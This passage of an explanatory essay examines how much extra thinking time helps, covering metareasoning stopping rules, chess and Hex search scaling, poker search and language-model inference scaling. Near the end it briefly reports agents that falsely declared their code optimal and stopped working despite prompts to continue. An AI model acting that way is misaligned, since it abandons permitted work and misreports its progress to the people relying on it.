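For the 50-year insight, the first thousandfold speed-up is useless and the second provides almost all the value. In practice, the planner has to bet on more thinking without knowing when the insight will come. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist (2026)* points out that people judge the value of continuing before they know the outcome, so thinking that was worth attempting can still end in failure. Returns can be logarithmic when averaged over many such bets. A single problem yields nothing until it is solved, but across problems of widely varying difficulty, each doubling of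 effort solves a similar share.

### Uneven returns and the one-step rule

As a real planning program runs, the quality of its solution often improves in a pattern somewhere between a smooth curve and a single jump. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, write that plots of solution quality from real algorithms "rarely show smoothly diminishing returns". They give one example but no count. A program planning a robot's movement may gradually shorten a path to the left of an obstacle, then discover a much better path to the right. No series of small adjustments turns the first path into the second, so the quality jumps.

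Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, agree that returns tend to diminish, but usually not throughout. Many algorithms need setup time before they improve anything. A route-planning program may also stop improving when no swap of two parts of the route makes it shorter, then improve again when it tries swapping three.

Their main example is a newspaper company that has five hours overnight to improve the delivery routes in three cities. It can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it could save 4 units by spending all of them on the third city, where five hours would achieve much less. The sixth hour therefore adds 1.5 units, more than half of what the first five save.

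Working out everything that might follow from a line of thought is hard, so many programs calculate the value of one more computation as if it were the last. This one-step rule is best when returns diminish steadily. When returns are uneven, programs that use it tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

Suppose a planner is 80% sure that route A is better than route B, and has a simulation that identifies the better route 70% of the time. One result favouring B would lower the planner's confidence in A to 63%, so the planner would still choose A. Since no single result can change the choice, a planner following the one-step rule would assign the simulation no value and never run it. If the simulation's errors are independent, two results favouring B would lower confidence in A to 42% and make the planner switch. A planner prepared to run two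 simulations would choose the better route 82.6% of the time instead of 80%.

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) measured how much worse a program can do when it considers only the value of the next step. Their program predicted one of two outcomes, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a deduction from its score for each. They trained a stopping rule that combined the value of the next step with the value of perfect information. Wherever the best policy used more than one piece of evidence, this rule scored between 6.8% and 35.8% higher than the one-step rule, and 20.3% higher on average. The value of the next step was enough to predict the value of continuing when the deduction was large, but the value of perfect information mattered more when it was small. A speed superintelligence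 uses very little calendar time for each thought, so it has more reason than a person to consider long chains of thought.

Still, one-step rules can work well if the thinker gets another chance to think. Lin and colleagues used one in planning programs that repeated the calculation at every step and could return to thinking after an action, and the programs performed well in their experiments. A one-step rule is more dangerous before an irreversible decision.

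### The cost of choosing what to think about

Metareasoning also takes time. Lin and colleagues showed that finding the ideal balance between planning and acting takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem. The planner would then have to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which raises another problem of the same kind, in an endless regress.

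Conitzer and Sandholm found that the newspaper company's problem is NP-complete even if the company knows exactly how much each hour will save in each city. This means that no known method solves every case exactly without the work growing very rapidly as the problem gets larger. Speed helps little with such growth, because if each extra item doubles the work, a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more items. The problem would be much easier if returns diminished smoothly, so uneven returns make it harder to divide thinking time as well as to know when to stop.

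The practical answer is to choose thoughts by quick rules. In their numerical example, Horvitz and Breese allowed 0.01 seconds to work out a stopping time of about nine seconds. Budd and colleagues note that it is counterproductive to spend longer deciding whether to think than thinking. They trained a neural network in advance to recognise when a planning program should continue, so that consulting it took almost no time. De Sabbata and colleagues worked with language models, some of which reason for too long on easy questions. They trained the models on reasoning scored by how much more likely it made the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. The models then wrote 23% to 32% fewer tokens than models trained with an earlier method, and were generally more accurate.

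Salla and Stepputtis (2026) had more mixed results in *Learning When to Think*. They trained programs to choose between one and eight rounds of computation before each action, on twelve tasks that included simulated robots and mazes. The programs averaged 3.3 rounds. They scored higher than the best program with a fixed number of rounds on seven tasks and lower on four. On a block-stacking task with rare mishaps, a program that always stopped after one round scored 0.634, while the program that could choose scored 0.592.

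Directing the effort well can also delay the point at which more thinking stops helping. *Thinking Before Thinking (2026)* compares language-model agents that explicitly reason about how to allocate their computation with agents that don't. The agents that did so performed better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. They also kept improving with larger budgets over ranges where the others often levelled off. A fast mind that seems to have stopped making progress on a problem may therefore be able to make more by changing how it works on it.

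### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian concluded that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for a machine. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best action at every instant, which is impossible because choosing takes time. A program that eventually finds the right answer is not much use either. They observe that it might choose the right chess move but take 10^50 times too long. Even a million-fold speed-up would leave it 10^44 times too slow.

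Bounded optimality is an alternative to choosing each thought individually. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on its machine would do better in its environment. The designer therefore chooses the whole program, including its rules for when to stop thinking. The designer does the demanding metareasoning once, and the program can then use quick rules that are occasionally wrong. Chess players likewise develop habits for deciding which moves to spend time on.

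The best program for one machine may be a poor choice for a faster one. In the worked example, a human planner learns to think for 2.3 days. Suppose someone copies that planner onto hardware with S = 1,000. If it still stops after 2.3 calendar days, it thinks for more than six subjective years and gets a net value of 77. If it stops after 2.3 subjective days, it finishes in about three calendar minutes and gets 90. To get 99.9, it has to learn to stop after 13 calendar minutes.

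## Searching further ahead in games

The benefit of extra thinking time is easiest to measure in games, because a program can play a copy of itself thousands of times with search time as the only difference.

### How a program searches

A chess program starts from the current position and lists every legal move, then the opponent's replies to each move, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. The resulting positions form a tree. A move by one side is called a half-move, or ply, and the average number of legal moves in a position is the branching factor, b. In chess b is about 35, so looking two plies ahead produces about 1,200 positions, four plies about 1.5 million, and six plies about 1.8 billion.

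In noughts and crosses a program can follow every branch to the end of the game. In chess it has to stop early and estimate the value of each position where it stops, called a leaf. Older programs made this estimate with hand-written rules, such as counting the pieces, and most newer ones use a neural network. The program then works backwards from the leaves, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest value on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the move with the lowest. Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, points out that this procedure would find the best move if the estimates were perfect. Deeper search is useful because the estimates are imperfect.

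The program can also skip much of the tree, which is called pruning. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, then tries a second move and finds that the first reply it examines wins its queen. It can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, since the opponent needs only one good reply. If the program always examined the best moves first, pruning would reduce the number of leaves from b^d to about b^(d/2) for a search d plies deep. The branching factor would in effect fall from 35 to its square root, 5.9, and the program would still choose the same move.

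Strong programs take more risks by skipping moves that look bad but haven't been proven bad. Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* reports programmer Ed Schröder's estimate that the program ProDeo has a branching factor of roughly 2, so each extra ply roughly doubles the search time.

### How much depth a speed-up buys

A program that can examine S times as many positions can search x plies deeper, where b^x = S. Therefore

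extra depth = log(S) ÷ log(b).

| S | b = 35 (no pruning) | b = 5.9 (ideal pruning) | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 plies | 1.3 plies | 3.3 plies |
| 1,000 | 1.9 plies | 3.9 plies | 10 plies |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 plies | 7.8 plies | 20 plies |

Without pruning, a thousandfold speed-up lets a program see about one more move by each side. At b = 2 it sees five more.

The strongest programs now do better than b = 2. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the project that develops the chess program Stockfish, lists how many positions different versions searched from the start of a game. Stockfish 17 reached depth 19 after 480,000 positions and depth 50 after 423 million, so searching 31 plies deeper took about 880 times as many positions. These depths are nominal, since the program cuts most lines short and follows a few much further. Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many positions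 as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49.

### The rating scale

Extra depth matters only if it wins games. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference D between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
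|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A score of 76% could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Frequent draws bring scores closer to 50% and shrink rating differences. Testers often reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side. In games of about a minute per player, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 72 rating points from one set of openings and by 164 from a set chosen to be unbalanced. Rating gains are therefore comparable only between tests with similar openings.

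### What extra time buys in chess

In 1982 Ken Thompson had his machine Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play itself with one side searching a ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply between depths 3 and 8 added 246 rating points on average, and that the gain showed no sign of shrinking. In a second experiment the next year, the gain was 217 points per ply. Each ply multiplies the work by roughly the same factor, so a constant gain per ply would mean that strength grows with the logarithm of thinking time.

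*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) noted that chess programs scored about 80% against copies searching one ply less, while in Othello and checkers each further ply helped less than the one before. It argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that the programs' frequent mistakes and unusually long games hid the effect. Heinz was not convinced by either side, because most of the earlier matches had 80 games or fewer and he estimated that at least 1,000 were necessary.

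He then ran 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. Searching 7 plies instead of 6 added 169 points, but searching 12 instead of 11 added 84. The deeper-searching copy won 56% of games in the shallowest match and 36% in the deepest. Draws rose from 31% to 52%, while the deeper-searching copy's losses stayed near 11%.

Tests that double the time instead of adding a ply support his conclusion. *Doubling of time control* reports results for Komodo 9.3 over eight successive doublings, with 3,000 games for each. The first doubling added 144 points and the last added 51. Together, the eight doublings multiplied the time by 256 and added 766 points.

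Stockfish games show the same decline between short and long games. In older tests from *Useful data*, having eight times as long as the opponent was worth about 390 points, or 130 per doubling, when the side with less time had 10 seconds per game. When that side had a minute, it was worth 218 points, or 73 per doubling.

*time odds matches*, last updated in 2021, compares 11 programs of different strengths. The table shows three of them.

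| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws at 8 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 | 44% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 | 89% |

Draws account for most of the difference between these programs, because two very strong players seldom produce a winner. When Stockfish 14 had two seconds a move against an opponent with one, its score and draw rate imply that it won about 13% of games and lost under 3%. With 16 seconds against eight, they imply that it won about 9% and lost 2%. In both matches, the side with more time won over four-fifths of the games that had a winner, compared with 78% for the much weaker Fruit. The figures for the longest searches are rough, since they depend on a few dozen decisive games.

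In February 2025 Pohl, who runs a rating list based on unbalanced openings, gave the program Torch 3 an extra 30% of time and measured a gain of 20 points, equivalent to about 53 per doubling. A commenter in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) claimed, without giving measurements, that top programs gain almost nothing from doubled speed. That claim is too strong for unbalanced openings.

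Deeper searches also keep changing the program's choice of move. Heinz describes an experiment in which the program Crafty searched 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. From the ninth ply on, each ply changed its preferred move in about 15% to 17% of positions. Since the gain per ply fell as much as it did, many of these changes must have been between moves of nearly equal value.

All these tests gave one program more time. Thinking in parallel, by adding processors, helped somewhat less. In the one-minute Stockfish games, using eight processor threads instead of one gained 179 points, while searching eight times as long on a single thread gained 218.

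### When a better player beats a faster one

Suppose one player is Q points stronger than another at equal speed, and each doubling of speed is worth g points. The weaker player then needs a speed-up of

S = 2^(Q/g)

to draw level. If the better player leads by 200 points, a fourfold speed-up is enough at g = 100. At g = 50 it takes 16-fold, and at g = 20 about a thousandfold. A small lead in quality can therefore be worth an enormous lead in speed once returns have flattened.

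*Useful data* reports a direct test. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match it. When Stockfish 17 had a minute, Stockfish 14 was still losing with eight times as long, and the project estimates that it would need about 16 times as long to break even. Stockfish 14 needed a larger multiple in the longer games because extra time had become less useful to it.

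Guid and Bratko used three programs to study more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the diminishing returns from deeper search depended partly on the quality of a program's evaluation function, which it uses to judge positions. Human chess players use extra time differently from programs, so their results need separate treatment.

### Training and searching in Hex

A player can also do its thinking before the game, through training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training trades off against search during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing itself and a tree search improves on its choices. He then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move.

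For every tenfold increase in training, a player could search about 15 times less and remain equally strong. For example, a network that searches 512 positions per move would play as well as one with ten times the training that searches about 34. If this trade-off held slightly beyond the range Jones tested, a thousandfold speed-up during play would improve play as much as about 350 times the training. It may not hold, because each network's gain from a larger search eventually levelled off.

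Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. He explains why the two are so close by saying that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time. The same odds arise in a simple lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. A player with S times as many draws as its opponent wins with probability S ÷ (S + 1), which is two-thirds at S = 2 and 99.9% at S = 1,000. Jones allowed that the similarity might be a coincidence. The pattern also stops at perfect play, which his best networks reached on a nine-by-nine board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling with training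 in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Searching with hidden cards

Poker is harder to search because a position has no fixed value when players hide their cards. Brown illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss counts double if either player shows scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, which makes every choice worth zero on average. A program that looks one step ahead and values all three choices at zero has no reason to keep to those proportions. If it plays rock 80% of the time and the others 10% each, an opponent who notices can always play paper and win an average of 0.6 points a round.

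Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, dealt with this problem in two stages. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, the full game has 10^161 decision points, so they first computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified version. The simplified version treated similar hands as identical, which reduced the 2.4 billion possibilities in the last betting round to 1.25 million groups. From the third round onwards, Libratus replaced the blueprint with a new strategy computed during play, considering every hand separately. If the opponent bet an amount the blueprint had left out, Libratus computed the strategy again with that bet included.

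To make the new strategy fit the rest of the game, the program let its imagined opponent choose during the search between playing on and taking the payoff that the blueprint predicted for its hand. This prevented the search from doing better against some hands by giving away too much against others.

In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading poker professionals over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm say that simplified strategies computed in advance had never been enough for superhuman play, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* calls repeated search during play the key breakthrough. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) found that repeating the search as a hand progressed greatly reduced exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to the best possible opponent. Carnegie Mellon University also reported that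 Libratus beat the earlier program Baby Tartanian8 by 63 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a margin of error of 28 thousandths. Libratus also had a newer blueprint, the strategy computed in advance, so the whole margin can't be attributed to live search.

Two years later a successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. Like chess programs, it searched only part of the way to the end of the game. According to Brown, Libratus cost about $100,000 in computing to train and ran on 1,200 processor cores, while Pluribus cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28. That is a more than 600-fold drop in training cost, but the two programs played different games, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the saving came from better search.

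### What games have and conflicts lack

A chess program can represent the position exactly and list every legal move, and the rules don't change during the game. It can therefore work out exactly what position a move will produce, using very little computation. On one desktop processor, Stockfish examines more than a million positions a second, and Jones could run about 1,000 whole games of Hex a second on one graphics chip. Each game also ends in a clear result, so programmers can tell whether a change to the program helped.

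A military commander may not know where the enemy is, and the enemy does not take turns. Poker programs can search well despite hidden information, but they can list every hand the opponent might hold and calculate its probability because the deck is known. A commander cannot list everything an enemy might have hidden in a wood.

The number of options is also much larger. If each side could choose among 1,000 actions at every step, a thousandfold speed-up would let a planner that considered all of them see one step further. Good judgement about which actions to ignore would help, but chess programs learned this from enormous numbers of games with known results, and there have been few wars to learn from.

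A deeper search can do harm if the simulator is wrong. A planner who compares a million plans in a simulation where lorries never break down will tend to choose one that depends on every lorry arriving. War simulators have errors of this kind, and more computing time does not correct them. Even with a perfect simulator, a faster player could not get a better result than the position allows against an opponent who plays perfectly.

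## What language models gain from more inference compute

A language model can work on any problem somebody can put into words, not just one with exact rules like chess, so its work is closer to the thinking a speed superintelligence would do in a conflict. Researchers can give the same model ten or a thousand times as much inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer, and measure how much its answers improve.

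### Ways to spend the compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, which is serial thinking. Self-revision is also serial, since the model criticises a finished answer and then writes a new one. With repeated attempts, which are parallel, several copies of the model answer the same question separately, and a program keeps one answer, often the most common. Search with a verifier is partly serial and partly parallel. The verifier is a test, proof checker or judge that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the search uses it to drop bad partial solutions and continue from good ones.

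*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes total tokens, which are all the tokens a model writes, from sequential tokens, which must be written one after another and so set the minimum wait. A thousand separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each use 10 million total tokens but only 10,000 sequential ones. A thousand copies of the model, or one copy running a thousand times faster, would finish them all in the time one copy normally needs for one attempt. But if the 10 million tokens form a single chain of reasoning, writing them takes just over two days at GPT-6 Astra's 54 tokens per second, and only a faster model can shorten that time.

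Three results from 2024 brought attention to these methods. OpenAI showed that its reasoning model o1 did better on competition mathematics the longer it reasoned, and that its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the other two results. Snell and colleagues found that a small model with more compute could match a larger one on questions the small model already solved some of the time. Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as it made more attempts. The models in all three studies are now obsolete. Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked at a wider range of tasks and at where the gains stop.

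### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts is right. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has p = 0.001, and a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. If p = 0, even a million attempts will all fail. This is the fast dog objection in numerical form, since speed increases the number of attempts without changing p.

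Problems differ in difficulty, so the formula has to be applied to each one before averaging. As Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, putting the average p into the formula overstates coverage. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test on 20% of attempts and never solves the other half. Its average p is 10%, which would give near-perfect coverage after 100 attempts, but the true coverage is 50%.

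Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty also applies to language models, so gains can grow with the logarithm of compute. The table covers five problems. Four form a series in which each is ten times harder than the one before, and the model cannot solve the fifth at any amount of compute.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
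| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average coverage | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 73% |

After the first ten attempts, each tenfold increase adds between 18 and 20 percentage points, because it is enough to solve roughly one more problem. The gains end at 80%, when only the impossible problem is left. A test that stopped at 1,000 attempts would show no sign of this ceiling.

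### When the verifier makes mistakes

A correct answer among many samples is useful only if something can pick it out. A proof checker does this almost perfectly. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines other kinds of verifier. In programming and most reasoning, the available verifiers are tests and language-model judges, which accept some wrong solutions.

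Let f be the chance that a wrong answer passes, and assume that every right answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and its verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts the 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would give the same proportion. If the model is right 0.1% of the time, about 9% of accepted answers are right. Harder problems therefore need more attempts, and their accepted answers are less reliable.

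A better verifier helps far more than extra attempts. In the first example, a second check that also passed 1% of wrong answers would raise the share of right answers to 99% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but often they aren't. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding more judges can make acceptance of a wrong answer more likely when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three judges will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges will accept it 98% of the time.

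Yang and colleagues measured how much models lose at this stage. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, app workflows (such as carrying out a request across several phone apps) and command-line work. They fixed the set of tasks before testing five low-cost models. In one method, a model wrote three answers, then read all three and picked one. On 60 mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next wrote at least one right answer to 38 but submitted a right answer to only 30. It had solved 31 with a single attempt.

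In programming, the five models together submitted 376 correct programs out of 500 with this method, compared with 419 from single attempts. Much of the loss occurred because the judging step often returned no usable choice, and the system then submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. When Yang and colleagues dropped the judge and instead chose the program that passed the most of the examples supplied with the task, the total was 453. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 cases, so these tests found a correct program in nearly every case where one existed. They also cut costs by 12% to 49%.

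### Where longer reasoning stops helping

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two open models reasoned about 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. If a model was about to stop early, the program added "Wait" to keep it going. When the reasoning budget ran out, the model had to answer.

| Reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
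|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

For R1-32B, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points, from 4,000 to 8,000 added 7.3, and from 8,000 to 16,000 added 1.1. The returns were roughly logarithmic up to 8,000 tokens and then nearly disappeared. They fell off sooner on easier problems. On another set of mathematics problems, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

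Zhou and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On one counting problem, R1-32B reached the correct answer, 220, within 4,000 tokens. It then rechecked the boundary cases, concluded it had counted some twice, and changed its answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer.

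It is less clear how much harm this does overall, and the evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline. R1-32B's fall from 55.8% to 54.9% amounts to about half a problem out of 60. On 198 graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues report that harmful changes begin to outnumber helpful ones at about 7,000 tokens, but accuracy in mathematics kept rising until 12,000, which could not happen if more answers were turning wrong than right.

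How long a model can usefully reason seems to depend on its training. Agarwal and colleagues generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models, on three sets of AIME problems and one set of science questions. Because harder problems lead to longer reasoning, they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same problems. On hard problems, DeepSeek R1 was right in 61% of its short attempts and 48% of its long ones, whereas Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short attempts and 45% of its long ones. On easy problems, short attempts did better for every model. The researchers suspect that the reinforcement learning method behind some models favours short reasoning, though they did not train models both ways to check.

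They also tested beam search, which keeps the N most probable partial answers at each step and extends them. A wider beam uses more compute and either made no difference or lowered accuracy, probably because it searches more thoroughly for probable text, which isn't necessarily correct. No single strategy was best for every model and problem, but with the best strategy for each type of model, accuracy rose steadily with the compute budget. A plateau in one method therefore doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit.

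In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) compared 19 open models on five tests. Accuracy levelled off at moderate compute on school-level mathematics and at much higher compute on competition problems and graduate science. Each model answered every question once with its normal settings, so these plateaus partly reflect differences between models, not just extra thinking by the same model. The study also found that 97% of the models tested used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones. A model that has been working on a question for a long time is therefore more likely to be failing at it than one that finished quickly.

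Looped models show saturation in an especially simple form. A looped model sends each token through some of its layers several times instead of once. This lets the model do more serial computation without writing anything extra. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained looped models with up to 1.3 billion weights and then varied the number of loops, T. The prediction error followed

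error = floor + Z × e^(−zT),

where Z and z are constants fitted to each model. This is the same curve as the quick approach to a ceiling in the worked example on when to stop thinking. The gains ran out near the average number of loops used in training, so a model trained with eight loops gained little from sixteen. Training with more loops lowered the floor. These are small models, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for large ones. If it does, faster hardware alone would give a looped model nothing beyond the depth its training prepared it for.

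### Revising a finished answer

Revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Yang and colleagues express the net change in accuracy as

(1 − p) × r − p × d,

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if p is below r ÷ (r + d). Suppose it repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% gains 5 points, while a model that starts at 90% loses 7. The better a model already is, the more reliable its self-criticism has to be.

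In SELF-POT, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had up to four times its normal budget to criticise and revise its work. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80% in mathematics but fell from 48.7% to 34.4% in app workflows, a loss of 23 tasks out of 160. Unlike in mathematics, the model reviewed its work so far after every two steps of a workflow, added advice for itself and continued. It could not undo a message it had sent or a file it had deleted. That may be why revision did so much harm, but the two kinds of task differ in too many ways to be sure.

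Outside feedback makes revision more useful. Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies found little benefit when models corrected their reasoning unaided, and more when tools, test results or the environment showed them what had gone wrong. A person rereading their own essay has the same difficulty, because they are checking it with the same judgement that led to the mistake.

### A weaker model with more compute

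Yang and colleagues also compared the five low-cost models with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that answered once. The table shows the average cost per task and Flash's best result with up to four times its normal budget.

| Task | Flash, one answer | Flash, more compute | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) | 95.0% ($0.103) |
| Programming | 99% ($0.013) | 99% ($0.027) | 93% ($0.028) |
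| App workflows | 48.7% ($0.020) | 51.2% ($0.020) | 92.5% ($0.097) |
| Command-line work | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.363) | 43.3% ($1.930) |

The improvement in mathematics came from writing three answers and choosing one. It closed about half of the gap to Opus 5.5, but the gain was only six problems out of 60, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Flash with extra compute was still less accurate than Opus. It cost more than Opus at DeepSeek's peak prices and slightly less at off-peak prices, which are about half as high.

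Extra compute closed almost none of the gap in workflows and none in command-line work. Flash had no gap to close in programming, where Opus would also have scored 99% if its test environment had included a common software library.

These budgets were at most four times the normal one, so they don't show what a thousandfold increase would do. The coverage formula suggests that if Flash has a small chance of completing a workflow that Opus completes easily, many attempts would produce a success, but a real workflow allows only one attempt. Even a simulator that allowed unlimited attempts would not help if Flash had no chance.

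Roberts and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to small models. They used over 100 models with fewer than a billion weights to study how best to divide a computing budget between training and repeated attempts. They found it best to train a much smaller model for much longer and then run it many times. But they measured success by coverage, which assumes that somebody can always recognise the right answer.

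### Tasks that take hours or days

People still had an advantage on long tasks in 2024. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used its RE-Bench benchmark to compare human experts with AI agents (language models that can use tools and act over many steps) on seven machine-learning research tasks. The agents were faster, but the experts made better use of additional time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

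Some agents from early 2026 had the same weakness. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and made each agent keep working until it used up a set budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. In some cases it fell from the start.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested much larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test, counting both the text a model reads and the text it writes. The limit for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, was 5 million tokens, about 80 times the usual budget. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and when the record of its work grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary.

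Larger inference budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics, expert questions and command-line work, and the gains often continued well past the usual budget limits. They helped less in software engineering and medicine. Newer models scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a test with a small budget can miss part of the difference between an old model and a new one. This matters for estimating the value of speed, because a plateau measured on an older model may not apply to newer models.

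In half of the main experiments, the model had a perfect verifier, which showed whether each submission was right. This mattered most on expert questions and software engineering. In the other half, the model had to judge for itself when it had finished. McFadyen and colleagues also compared a single long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best on questions that a model answers from knowledge and reasoning alone, and worst on tasks that require building things step by step in a computer environment, where each new attempt starts from nothing.

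*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines when an agent does better to start again than to continue. It rates an agent's solutions on the Elo scale from chess, comparing the same agent at different token budgets. With independent attempts, using ten times the tokens always adds 400 points. This follows from the lottery Jones used to explain results in Hex. In that lottery, a side with ten times as many attempts wins 91% of the time, which is the win rate that a 400-point lead predicts. A win means only that one solution is better, possibly by very little.

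Across four agent systems and four benchmarks, every system improved with a larger budget. At small budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase, so continuing to work on a solution was better than making fresh attempts. At larger budgets the gain fell below 400, and the extra tokens were better spent on new sessions. Such a decline would remove a greatly sped-up mind's advantage over a crowd of copies, since the copies can start new sessions as well as it can.

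An agent's own history can keep it from making good use of more inference compute. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents trying to speed up a small program for a graphics chip. They repeatedly declared their versions optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them did not help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had already decided to stop. A person given a subjective decade to think would face a similar problem, and would probably benefit from asking someone who had not already spent years on the question.

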